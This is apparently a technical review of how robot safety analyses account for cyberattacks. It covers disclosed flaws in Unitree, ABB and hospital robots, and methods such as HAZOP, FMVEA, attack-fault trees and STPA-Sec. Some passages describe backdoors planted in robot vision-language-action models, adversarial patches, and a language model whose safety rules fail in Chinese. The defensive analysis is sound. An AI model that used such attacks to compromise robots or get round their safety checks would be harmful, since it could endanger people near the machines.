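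An attacker could also change a robot's speed limits and brake characteristics. Both affect how large the protective field must be, the zone around the robot in which a scanner triggers a stop. In the formula for the field's radius, each extra second of reaction time adds the distance that the robot and a walking person cover in that second. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second and the person at 1.6, a delay of a tenth of a second before the brakes act requires a field 26 centimetres larger. The installed field would stay the same size, and the calculation in the safety case would still look correct because it assumes the limits the engineers set.

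These attacks require the attacker to reach the controller, and makers of industrial robots generally treated the factory's internal network as trusted. That was already optimistic in 2017. Quarta and colleagues used public search services to find 28 industrial robots directly on the internet. They also surveyed robot specialists, though only 20 answered. About 30% of those had robots that were accessible from the internet, and more than half did not consider an attack realistic.

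Trend Micro's *Rogue Automation* reports a vulnerable app in an online store for industrial robot software, and weaknesses in the programming environments of eight manufacturers, including Fanuc, Kuka and Universal Robots. Relying on a robot's task program also means trusting the add-ons and programming tools used with it.

### Robots that strangers could set up

Much of the recent work concerns the Chinese company Unitree, which sells four-legged and humanoid robots at comparatively low prices. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, explains that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. The number of flaws found in Unitree's robots is therefore a poor guide to whether other makers' robots are safer.

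In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth interface that owners use to connect Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. Anyone within Bluetooth range could gain complete control of the robot's computer. The flaw affected two quadrupeds, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability records of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, these robots share firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, so one mistake exposed all four models. The published demonstration only reboots the robot, but Makris and Finisterre say an infected robot could find and infect others nearby.

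The design assumed that whoever sets up the robot is its owner. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same assumption in several other parts of the Go2. The paper examines the robot's wireless connections, phone app, cloud service and hardware, and lists ten weaknesses. The table groups them by the access an attacker needs.

| Access needed | Weakness | What the attacker gains |
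|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth range | One encryption key for all robots; predictable opening message; exposed Wi-Fi password | Entry to the set-up process and to the owner's network |
| A position between the app and the cloud service | No real check of the server's identity | Login data and control messages |
| The same Wi-Fi network | Default password for remote login | Control of the robot's software |
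| A malicious app on the owner's phone | Unprotected relay in Unitree's own app | The ability to send movement commands |
| Details from set-up, or copied cloud requests | Weak checks when someone claims a robot; weak checks when someone gives one up | Ownership of the robot's account |
| A USB connection | Unprotected firmware | Lasting control at the lowest level |
| A conversation with the robot | Safety rules that work in English but not in Chinese | Insults and unsafe dialogue |

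Only the last row concerns the language model, so the other nine weaknesses would remain even if Unitree had trained that model perfectly. Huang and colleagues note that remote login bypasses every layer above it, including the model's safety rules, and would let an attacker disable the robot's safety subsystems. Their evidence concerns access to the robot, and they report no trials in which a hijacked Go2 endangered anyone.

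Set-up remained a weak point. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) reported tests by Benn Jordan, who found that the Wi-Fi password field on a Unitree quadruped could be used to run arbitrary commands. The robot's laser sensor also sits below its head, which blocks much of the view to the sides and rear. Jordan dropped a plan to have the robot guard chickens because it might have trampled them. With such blind spots, obstacle detection offers limited protection against a bad command, whether from an attacker or the owner.

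Three months later, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two flaws in the G1 EDU humanoid, each of which gave an attacker control of the computer that runs its walking. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a nearby attacker could exploit the first without Bluetooth pairing or credentials, in firmware up to version 1.5.2. Unitree had by then protected the set-up process with a key for each robot, which only its cloud service could unlock. The encryption was sound, but as The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains, the service gave the key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme also showed that one G1 could take over another, in a test with two robots in one room. It is unknown how far such an infection would spread through a warehouse.

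### Flaws in the software around the models

The other G1 flaw, CVE-2026-76639, is in the service that runs the robot's chatbot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that this service barely checked the files it accepted as background knowledge for the chatbot. An attacker on the robot's network could get from the service to the computer that controls walking. An assurance case might easily miss this route by leaving out the chatbot, which only answers visitors' questions and doesn't control any movement.

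Laflamme writes that an attacker with full control of a G1 could, among other things, replace its onboard image-recognition models or plant backdoors in them, tamper with its perception and movement, and disable collision detection on the roughly 40-kilogram robot. Laflamme did not demonstrate these actions.

The most successful backdoor attacks on vision-language-action models required full access to the model and its training. A software flaw on the computer that trains, stores or runs the model could give an outsider much of that access. If the attacker replaces the model, the compromise could outlast the flaw, because an update that repairs the software does not necessarily restore the original weights. To rule this out, the owner has to compare the installed model with a copy known to be good.

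### Repairs, and what a count of flaws can show

Makers have reacted very differently. For the hospital robots, the table relies on HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the US health department.

| Robot | Maker's response | State of the fix | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB IRB140 (2017) | Confirmed the flaws and issued an advisory | Patched or mitigated | Quarta and colleagues |
| Aethon TUG (2022) | Checked the firewalls at all sites | Fixed in version 24 | HC3 |
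| Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1 (2025) | Stopped answering the researchers in July; public statement on 29 September | Most fixes complete, according to Unitree, with updates to follow | IEEE Spectrum |
| Unitree Go2, ten weaknesses (2025) | None reported | None reported | Huang and colleagues |
| Unitree G1 EDU (2026) | Added an ownership check to its cloud service in July; paid the researcher a reward | Firmware 1.5.5.0 of 1 September reportedly blocks the attack; Laflamme has not checked it | Modern Robotics & A.I. |
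| Shark vacuums (2026) | Changed its cloud service | Fixed on 20 July | Modern Robotics & A.I. |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 (2026) | None reported | No solution reported | Modern Robotics & A.I. |

The Raven II is not in the table because it is a research platform and the remedy came from the researchers. Bonaci and colleagues encrypted the traffic between console and robot and found no noticeable extra processor load and about 3 megabytes of additional memory use. They recommend that any robot operated over a public network should at least authenticate every message, and the overhead they measured gives little reason not to.

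Unitree's handling of vulnerability reports improved between 2025 and 2026. Makris and Finisterre went public after months of trying to get an answer, whereas Laflamme praised the company's security team for its quick response. The type of repair matters as well as the speed. SharkNinja, which makes the vacuums, could protect all of them at once by changing its cloud service, without any action from owners. A firmware update protects a robot only once someone installs it. Factories often delay updates because they can stop production or introduce new errors, and industrial robots stay in service for a long time. An assurance case that cites a patch therefore needs evidence that the patch is installed on the particular robot.

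One of ABB's replies shows how safety and security engineers can misunderstand each other. Quarta and colleagues had found that the controller stored users' passwords in an easily readable form. ABB considered this to be by design, because the accounts were there more for safety than for security, giving users different roles and keeping them from making mistakes. That is a legitimate safety measure against a careless technician, but the accounts gave very little protection against an intruder, and so very little support for any claim in a safety case that only authorised staff can change the speed limits.

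On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to a summary of the group's first analysis in Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could exploit 79% of the 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, and only eight required someone to touch the hardware. Among the 255 flaws specific to robots, attackers could exploit about two thirds over a network without a login or any action by the user.

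The group found confirmed fixes for only half of the robot flaws, compared with 90% of those in AI software. A flaw without a confirmed fix may have been fixed, but nobody writing an assurance case should assume that it has been. The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety. That figure is the group's own estimate of possible effects, not a count of actual attacks.

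## Fault trees and failure tables that include attacks

A safety case for a robot normally depends on the assumption that its analysts have found all the hazards. Engineers devised the methods for finding them decades ago, for parts that break and people who make mistakes. Researchers have extended these methods to deliberate causes, because an attacker can also gain access to a robot's software, settings and models. Identifying accidental and deliberate causes of harm in one analysis, or in linked analyses, is called co-analysis.

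Most of the extensions keep the original procedure and add attacks to the possible causes. Safety engineers can therefore learn them quickly, but they have to describe an attacker in a format designed for component faults, such as a faulty valve. This causes little trouble when they are only listing what could go wrong, but much more when they estimate how likely each item is.

### Guide words for functions and data flows

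In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through a system piece by piece and considers how each piece could depart from its intended behaviour, using guide words such as "too much", "too little" and "too late". In an example from Gleirscher and colleagues, the team applies the guide words to a collaborative robot's speed and considers the robot doing a particular task too fast, too slowly or too late. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation.

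Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, describe a security-informed HAZOP that they use at Adelard. It concentrates on data flows, the messages and values that pass between components:

1. The team draws the system's architecture and marks the data flows.
2. It applies the guide words to each flow, including some extra ones for security.
3. For each deviation, it lists malicious acts beside the accidental causes.
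4. Safety and security specialists together judge how likely somebody is to exploit each vulnerability, what would follow, and how well the countermeasures would work.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the analysis regularly while the system is in use, and again whenever a safety-related component changes or someone reports a vulnerability.

They tried the method on an autonomous research vehicle, concentrating on the machine-learning components that detect objects and combine sensor data. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge of the vehicle because, they argue, anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it. The same is true of a robot that runs an openly available model.

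The team concluded that attacks on the learned components were a credible threat if an attacker could modify their inputs or outputs. One entry in the hazard log listed both a hardware fault and a deliberate cause for a failure of the advanced cruise control, which would make the vehicle perform an emergency stop. Frequent emergency stops are themselves a hazard, particularly in the middle of a junction. Bloomfield and colleagues recommended automatic checks that the camera feed is live and the picture is good enough.

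Those checks would catch a broken cable or a dirty lens, but probably not an adversarial patch, which leaves the camera working normally. The HAZOP identified the right data flow, but a safeguard against the accidental cause may not protect against the deliberate one, so the team needs to check which of the listed causes each safeguard covers.

The vehicle's conventional software was vulnerable too. An attacker who sent a false target speed to the planner could crash the vehicle into obstacles that its laser sensor had correctly detected. The vehicle was not built to automotive standards, so the findings are weak evidence about production cars. The results of a HAZOP also depend heavily on the skill of the people who take part. Gleirscher and colleagues consider this the main limitation of all such structured methods.

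### A list of threats

Security analysts have their own list of prompts, STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced in 1999. Each letter stands for a type of threat that violates a property the system should have. Karachristou and Clark's *Impact of security on safety* applies the list to a welding cell with a collaborative robot. The paper is a companion to Bloomfield and colleagues' guidance with the same title.

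| Threat | Property it violates | Example from the welding cell |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A device poses as the operator's hand-held unit and sends commands |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters the robot's state, and the operator loses control or gets hurt |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did what | Someone deletes logs or suppresses an alarm |
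| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone copies log data |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone floods the robot with commands or triggers its emergency stop |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary user obtains administrator rights |

After choosing countermeasures, Karachristou and Clark go through the list again, because a countermeasure can introduce new threats. A camera that recognises operators' faces, for example, gives attackers another way into the system.

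STRIDE helps analysts find threats, but it does not show how each one would affect the robot or the people beside it. Each threat in the last three rows of the table could cause a minor problem or a disaster, depending on what the robot is doing. To work out the effects, analysts have to connect the list of threats to a safety method.

### Failure tables with attackers in them

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, goes back to the US Department of Defense in the 1950s. Engineers divide a system into components and list the ways each component can fail. For each failure mode, they use a table to record the cause, the effect on the whole system, the severity and, where possible, the frequency.

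In *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues added rows for attacks to the FMEA table and named the result failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis, or FMVEA. For each component, the analyst uses STRIDE to find threat modes, the ways in which its security can fail, then records the effect and severity as for an ordinary failure. The analyst lists a vulnerability in place of the failure's cause, along with a threat agent, the person who would exploit it, because a vulnerability has no effect unless someone exploits it.

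FMVEA uses an attack probability score instead of a frequency. The score ranges from 4 to 12 and is the sum of four ratings, each from 1 to 3: the attacker's motivation, the attacker's capabilities, how easily an attacker can reach the system, and how common the system's technology is.

Schmittner and colleagues tried this on an engine test stand whose measuring devices communicate with a local console by cable and with a maintenance system over a mobile phone network. The table shows what an attacker could do by posing as a measuring device.

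| Attacker's action | Effect | Severity | Score, insider | Score, hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends false measurements | Measurements become unreliable | Critical | 8 | 7 |
| Sends false data about the device's condition | Unnecessary maintenance | Marginal | 9 | 8 |
| Intercepts login details | No immediate danger | Insignificant | 9 | 8 |
| Intercepts changes to the configuration | Engine and test stand could be destroyed | Catastrophic | 8 | 7 |

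The severity column is useful because it separates attacks that would only waste a technician's time from ones that could wreck the machine. The scores are less useful because all eight lie between 7 and 9, even though an insider with a grudge and an opportunistic hacker are very different attackers. Schmittner and colleagues also warn that they have not calibrated the scores against failure probabilities, so a score of 8 doesn't show whether an attack is more or less likely than a worn bearing.

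FMEA covers one cause at a time, and Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that FMVEA can miss multi-stage attacks. For example, the third row of their table rates stolen login details as insignificant because they harm nobody directly, even though they give the attacker access to the measuring device. An analyst might have given the flaw in the chatbot service of Unitree's G1 humanoid a low severity for the same reason.

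Car makers start from the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in the functional safety standard ISO 26262. It rates each dangerous event by its severity, how often a car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could still avoid harm. *SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) combines HARA with STRIDE. Analysts use STRIDE to list threats to the vehicle's systems, then classify how probable each threat is, which determines how many countermeasures the developers should consider. Finally, they work out what a successful attack would contribute to the hazards and include this in the safety analysis.

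*Safety goals in vehicle security analyses* goes in the other direction. The safety engineers hand over the goals from their HARA, and the security analysts treat each one as another asset to protect and rate how feasible an attack on it would be. This ensures that somebody considers an attack on every safety goal. But a hazard that the safety engineers missed has no goal, so it would not reach the security analysts.

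### Attack-fault trees

A failure table starts from the parts and works towards the accident, whereas a fault tree starts from the accident and works back to its causes. Engineers have used fault trees since the early 1960s, and security analysts adopted the same kind of diagram in the 1990s, calling it an attack tree. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017) combined the two, so that one tree can include both part failures and attacks.

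Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging safety and security in complex systems*, give a simple example in which the event at the top is a drone crashing into a person. A damaged rotor could cause this, and so could losing control of the drone's path. A calculation error or lost messages could lead to that loss of control, and messages could go missing because an attacker floods the network. The events at the bottom of such a tree are either component failures or attack steps. Gates connect them to the events above:

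- An AND gate passes the event upwards only if all the events below it occur.
- An OR gate passes it upwards if at least one of them occurs.

If two events A and B are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other, the probabilities are

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) · P(B)

For an OR gate with n independent input events, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ).

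Independence is often a reasonable assumption for component failures, but not for the steps of an attack. Steiner and Liggesmeyer explain in *Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of CFTs Taking Security Causes into Account* that an attacker who completes the first step will most probably attempt the next, because the steps are parts of one plan. Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities therefore makes the whole attack look less likely than it is. Steiner and Liggesmeyer suggest assigning a probability to the complete attack instead.

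OR gates pose a different problem because fault trees and attack trees calculate them differently. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) note in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* that a fault tree combines the probabilities below an OR gate, while an attack tree takes only the highest. The rules differ because each worn part adds a separate chance of failure, whereas an attacker with two ways in will choose the better one. A tree that contains both kinds of event must use one of these rules at each OR gate, and the choice affects the probability calculated for the top event.

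*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) assigns probabilities to component failures, but gives each attack step a cost instead of a probability. An attack step always succeeds if the attacker pays its cost. For example, suppose a system has two components and shuts down if either one goes down. Each component goes down only if it fails by accident, with a probability of 0.5, and the attacker also spends 10 units attacking it. In the tree, each component is an AND gate, and an OR gate joins the two.

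| Attacker's plan | Highest possible cost | Probability of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack one component without knowing what has failed | 10 | 0.5 |
| Attack both without knowing what has failed | 20 | 0.75 |
| See what has failed, then attack one failed component | 10 | 0.75 |

The OR formula gives 0.75 because an attack on both components fails only if neither has broken down, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An attacker who can see the failures before attacking has the same chance of success at half the cost. The average cost is even lower, at 7.5, because a quarter of the time nothing has failed and the attacker spends nothing.

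Real components do not fail half the time, but this toy example quantifies the advantage an attacker gains by waiting for the right moment, an advantage that ordinary fault trees leave out. In the STRIDE table above, copying a robot's logs is therefore more dangerous than it looks if the logs show which parts have failed, because the attacker can use them to choose that moment.

### When safety and security requirements interact

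A safety requirement and a security requirement can reinforce each other, conflict, or be independent. Kriaa and colleagues distinguished four relations in an earlier survey, and Kolb and colleagues defined them more precisely for use in trees.

*Conditional dependency* means that a system can meet one requirement only if it meets another. Kolb and colleagues cite a battery charging system whose designers modelled the effects of tampering, false identities and denial of service. This system was safe only under certain assumptions about these attacks, so its safety depended on its security.

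*Reinforcement* means that meeting one requirement also helps meet another. In Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's example, a component goes down only if it has failed and someone has also attacked it. More reliable components therefore make attacks less effective, and better protection against attacks makes failures less harmful. Earlier work called this mutual reinforcement, but Kolb and colleagues point out that the benefit may go only one way.

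*Antagonism* is a conflict between requirements. The standard example is a door that should be locked to keep burglars out and unlocked to let people escape a fire. *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* (Asplund, McDermid and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case from a ship. One function made the engines more efficient for a while but wore them out in the long run, and anyone on board could use it. The security engineers wanted to require a password and lock people out after repeated mistakes. The safety engineers objected that the crew might need the function in an emergency, when people mistype passwords. The safety engineers proposed locking the room instead, so that the crew could deal with access at a calmer time. The security engineers accepted this, although it meant having no record of who had used the function.

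*Independence* means that neither requirement affects the other. In the drone tree, rotor condition and network security are independent. For example, a flood of messages does not damage a rotor.

Antagonism is the hardest of the four to draw. In a tree with only AND and OR gates, adding an event can never make the accident less likely. A locked door makes one kind of harm more likely and another less likely, so the tree also needs a NOT gate, which ordinary fault trees and attack trees do not have. A NOT gate passes an event upwards when the event below it does not occur.

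Asplund and colleagues try to catch such conflicts early with a table that links security properties of data to properties that matter for safety. Losing availability, for instance, can affect whether data arrive on time and in the right order. When engineers in one discipline propose a change, they look up the affected properties and ask colleagues in the other to check them. In a recent project, 16% of the requirements concerned security, and 5% of these had unexpected interactions with safety.

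That is less than 1% of the requirements, yet Asplund and colleagues estimate that finding the interactions early could save 20% of the cost. The estimate seems to rest on their figure that late software changes can cost up to 25 times as much as the original work. If so, a project would save 20% only if every one of these interactions led to a change at that maximum cost, and the typical saving would be smaller.

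### What the surveys found

Kolb and colleagues compared 14 methods that analyse safety and security with a model of the system. They built the locked-door example in each method where they could, and examined which relations the method could express, what it could calculate, and how large its published examples were. Half of the methods combine fault trees with attack trees. Most of the others model the system's architecture or, in the case of STAMP, its control loops.

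Only five methods could express all four relations: attack-fault trees, Boolean driven Markov processes (trees whose events can change state over time), Bayesian networks, and the modelling languages Alloy and Event-B. The two languages do not calculate probabilities, but they are good at exposing contradictions. In Event-B, the requirements for the door were consistent only on the assumption that a fire and a burglary never happen at the same time, which nobody can guarantee.

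The survey found that none of the methods added anything designed specifically for interactions between safety and security. They combined existing safety and security models and calculated the same quantities as before, such as the mean time until a failure. The survey also found no proper study of trade-offs between safety and security and no large case studies; the largest attack-fault tree had 24 gates. The examples included a chemical plant, an oil pipeline and a tyre-pressure monitor, but no learned controller.

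Some of this has since changed. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method calculates the trade-off between an attacker's cost and the probability of failure, though its case study is the same oil pipeline. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) adds countermeasures to the trees and applies them to a smart grid and to aerospace. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) applies trees with countermeasures to satellites, but still cites the finding that no model represents the interactions precisely.

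There is also hardly any common practice to cite when justifying the choice of method in an assurance case. In *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems*, Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille (2020) reviewed 95 publications and found many methods in use, none of which clearly stood out. Only four of the publications covered development from start to finish.

### Whether an attack has a likelihood

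The main objection to putting attacks into safety methods is that attackers adapt. A failure rate is useful because next year's bearings will wear out much as last year's did. Asplund and colleagues point out that attackers invent new methods and use attacks that do not appear in any historical data. Attackers also react to countermeasures, so a measured attack rate could go out of date because defenders acted on it.

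Few data on attacks are available. Steiner and Liggesmeyer note that companies keep most successful attacks secret because they fear losing their customers' trust. Schmittner and colleagues cite an experiment in which the security company Trend Micro put three decoy industrial systems online and recorded 39 attacks in 28 days. The experiment shows that people attack industrial equipment on the internet, but it is weak evidence of how often a particular robot on a factory's internal network would be attacked. Schmittner and colleagues advise against using such figures in calculations.

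An analyst can describe the attacker instead of counting attacks. Karachristou and Clark's profiles cover who the attacker is, how close they can get, what equipment and knowledge they have, and what they want. With such a profile, the analyst can work out what a former employee with network access could do to the robot without knowing how many former employees will try. The result depends on the profile's accuracy, and Pekaric and colleagues warn that inaccurate profiles can create a false sense of security.

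Cost is another substitute for likelihood, and it accounts for attackers who adapt because the calculation lets them choose their best plan. However, Steiner and Liggesmeyer expect the necessary tools to become better and cheaper over time. Costs can also fall sharply after the first success. An adversarial patch can be expensive to design, but printing a second copy costs almost nothing. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg partly accounts for this by treating an attacker with a fixed budget for one attempt separately from one who attacks many similar systems and cares about the average cost.

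Steiner and Liggesmeyer keep probabilities for accidental failures but rate the likelihood of attack steps only as low, medium or high. An AND gate takes the lowest rating below it, because the hardest step decides whether the attack succeeds, and an OR gate takes the highest. The top event then has both a probability and a rating, which the analyst never merges.

The example is a pump that gives patients painkillers, with a security flaw modelled on one that researchers had found in a real product. The event at the top of the fault tree is a wrong dose without an alarm. The accidental causes together have a probability of about one in ten million. The attack requires physical access to the pump's network port and then to a service that asks for no password, and both steps rate as high. An engineer who saw only the result for accidental causes would consider the pump very safe, but seeing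 both results together makes the problem obvious.

Rough ratings also have weaknesses. Under the rule for AND gates, an attack with five medium steps gets the same rating as an attack with one. And if one design has the lower probability and another has the lower attack rating, analysts can't say which is safer unless someone decides which measure matters more.

Steiner and Liggesmeyer also advise designers to ensure that an attack alone cannot cause the accident. If a safeguard must also fail by chance, the accident can be no more probable than that failure. This advice is sound as long as the attacker cannot make the safeguard fail. In the welding cell, the limit no longer applies once an attacker disables the range finder.

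Pekaric and colleagues, by contrast, do give attacks a rate. Their software builds attack-fault trees automatically for a drone that runs on ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. It finds out which programs and libraries are running, looks up their known vulnerabilities in public databases, and attaches these to a fault tree that a safety expert has drawn. For each vulnerability it takes a published score s, which estimates the probability that somebody will exploit it, and converts it into a constant rate λ:

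λ = −ln(1 − s) / 30 days

This is the stable rate that, according to the objection, does not exist. The score also concerns exploitation anywhere in the world, not attacks on this drone. Pekaric and colleagues reply that they are interested only in how the result changes, not in its absolute value. If the risk rises after a software change, the drone can adapt, for instance by breaking off its mission and flying back. That is a reasonable use of a doubtful number, but it would not support a claim that the probability of a crash is below some fixed limit.

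The databases are also of limited use for a robot with a learned controller. An analyst can use them to find an outdated library on the computer that runs the model, but they would normally have no entry for an adversarial patch or a planted backdoor. The analyst would have to add such an attack to the tree by hand and then find a rate for it. Experiments on learned controllers do not provide this rate, because they measure how often an attempted attack succeeds, and nobody has measured how often attacks will be attempted.

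## Control-loop analysis for safety and security

The tree and table methods need an estimate of how likely an attack is, and nobody has a good one. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does not use likelihood. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, and then for anything that could lead to those commands, however improbable. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) treat safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when the people, computers and organisations that control a system do not keep its behaviour within safe limits.

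### Accidents in which nothing broke

The Mars Polar Lander was designed to slow its descent with engines, which its software had to switch off at touchdown. Sensitive sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software requirements did not mention this. The programmers had the software start early to spread the load on the processor, so it was running when the legs unfolded. It switched the engines off 40 metres above the ground.

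*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the crash around a control loop. False feedback made the computer's record of the situation wrong, so it gave a command that would have been correct on the ground. Every part met its specification, so an analyst who listed only the ways parts could break would have missed the cause.

Leveson and Thomas also describe a case in which a security measure caused damage even though there was no thief. A car rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device worked as intended, but cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so it disabled the rental cars on board. They could not drive off in port, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

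A manipulated learned controller can look much like the lander, because an adversarial patch changes a robot's movements without breaking any part.

### The four steps of an analysis

The handbook's main example is a computer that can brake an aircraft automatically after landing. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, which can involve anything the stakeholders value, from human life to sensitive information. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to these losses, such as an aircraft that slows down too little on landing. "Brake failure" is not a hazard in this sense because it is only one possible cause of that state, and analysts who start from one cause tend to overlook the others.

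In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they receive. The crew can set the brake computer or switch it off, the computer commands the wheel brakes, and sensors report the wheel speeds and the weight on the wheels. Each controller, human or machine, has a process model, which represents the thing it controls, and a control algorithm, which uses that model to choose commands.

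The third step is to find the unsafe control actions, the commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation. There are four types.

| Type | Example from the brake computer |
|---|---|
| A necessary command does not come | No braking after landing, although the crew has armed the system |
| A command comes when it is dangerous | Braking during a normal take-off |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
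| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed |

Analysts turn each unsafe control action into a constraint, for example that an aircraft's computer must not brake during a normal take-off. They have to keep an action on the list of unsafe actions even if a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard does not work. For a robot, they list the dangerous movements that a model could command, including those for which a separate system is supposed to stop the arm.

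Finally, the analysts construct loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why the system might not carry out a safe one. For example, the brake computer might have lost power. Even with nothing broken, it might have assumed that its previous command had worked and that the aircraft was already braking.

### Where attacks enter the loop

Leveson and Thomas say the description of an unsafe control action should state the real situation, not what the controller believes. "The computer brakes during take-off" is correct, while "the computer brakes because it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" adds a cause. This rule helps with security because the list of dangerous commands stays the same whether the cause is an accident or an attack. Only the last step of the analysis changes, when Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider whether and how an adversary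 could have introduced a flaw in the control algorithm.

The attacks on robots described earlier fit the handbook's causes fairly well.

| Cause in the control loop | Attack that produces it |
|---|---|
| False feedback leads to a wrong process model | An adversarial patch in the camera's view |
| The control algorithm is flawed | A backdoor planted during training |
| Another controller sends an unsafe command | A stranger's commands, relayed by the server of a hospital's delivery robots |
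| The system does not carry out a safe command | An intruder takes over the Raven II, which then discards the surgeon's commands |
| A human controller has a wrong process model | A hand-held unit shows "motors off" while the motors are on |

The first two rows are harder to separate in a robot than in an aircraft, because a vision-language-action model may not contain a separate set of beliefs that an engineer could inspect. The analyst can still list the dangerous movements, since that requires only the command and the situation, but explaining why the model might produce them is harder.

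### STPA-Sec and STPA-SafeSec

William Young and Nancy Leveson presented STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, in 2013. It keeps STPA's four steps in the same order, but analysts begin by listing vulnerabilities instead of hazards. In STPA-Sec, a vulnerability is a state of the whole system that can lead to a security loss, such as a car that is unlocked without anyone noticing, rather than a flaw in a component.

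Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, explain why analysts might focus on vulnerabilities rather than threats. Threats keep changing, and analysts cannot foresee them all, but controlling one vulnerability may stop several threats, including unknown ones.

The comparison works less well for a learned controller. Engineers can easily write the constraint that a patch must not change the robot's movement, but they cannot yet build a model that reliably satisfies it. They would have to enforce a weaker constraint outside the model, such as a speed limit. STPA also does not model the attacker, so its results can be ranked by the severity of the losses but not by how easily somebody could cause them. This makes it hard to decide which defense to strengthen first.

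*STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) starts from the view that older methods such as HAZOP are ill-suited to power grids, water networks and other systems that tightly combine computers with physical processes. Its main differences from STPA-Sec are that it combines safety and security analysis in one procedure, so a team does not have to run STPA and STPA-Sec separately, and that it includes security losses unrelated to safety. Analysts also map the abstract control structure to the real components.

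The mapping matters because the handbook advises analysts to leave such details out at first. A remote pilot's command to a drone may pass through an encoder, a network switch, a radio transmitter, a satellite and a receiver, but the first diagram shows a single arrow. That is enough for deciding which commands are dangerous, but an attacker would target the equipment that the arrow represents. In Unitree's G1 humanoid, the route from the chatbot service to the computer that controls walking would not appear in a diagram of what commands the legs. It could show up once the analysts had assigned each function to an actual computer and drawn the network between them.

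Neither method specifies whether safety or security specialists should go first when they work in sequence. Researchers who tried both orders on an autonomous boat identified more safety risks when the security analysis came first. This is a single case, but it counts against the common practice of finishing the safety analysis before the security check.

### A car's digital key, step by step

Yu and colleagues used STPA-Sec on a system that lets drivers lock and unlock a car with a smartphone. It consists of the phone, a cloud server and a controller for the doors, which communicate by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. The analysis covers deliberate causes only and assumes that the system otherwise works properly. One chain from their results runs as follows:

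1. **Losses.** The owner loses the car or something in it, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers.
2. **Vulnerability.** The car does not lock, and nobody notices.
3. **Command.** In the control structure, the user commands the doors to lock or unlock.
4. **Insecure control action.** Somebody tricks the user into sending the wrong command.
5. **Loss scenarios.** An attacker has changed the phone's interface so that it leads the user to the wrong command, or the user sees a false report of the car's state.
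6. **Constraint.** The analysts reverse the scenario, or they specify what the system must do if it happens anyway.

Reversing the false-report scenario gives the constraint that the user must never see a false state. The other kind of constraint would require the system to detect a false report and react to it.

The end of the chain exposes a weakness in the constraint Yu and colleagues set at the start, that the user must be able to detect a failure to lock. If the user relies on the phone for this, an attacker who falsifies its report defeats both the locking and the detection. The operator of an industrial robot with a falsified display has the same problem, but the hazard is a moving arm rather than an unlocked car. In both cases, the designers need some sign of the machine's state that does not pass through the compromised part.

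### Attackers and secrets

STPA-Sec's critics include Christoph Schmittner, who also helped develop the failure tables that account for attackers. According to Yu and colleagues, he and two co-authors found in 2016 that STPA-Sec gives too little guidance on deliberate causes, leaves out data exchanges that are not directly part of controlling the process, and does not cover properties such as confidentiality.

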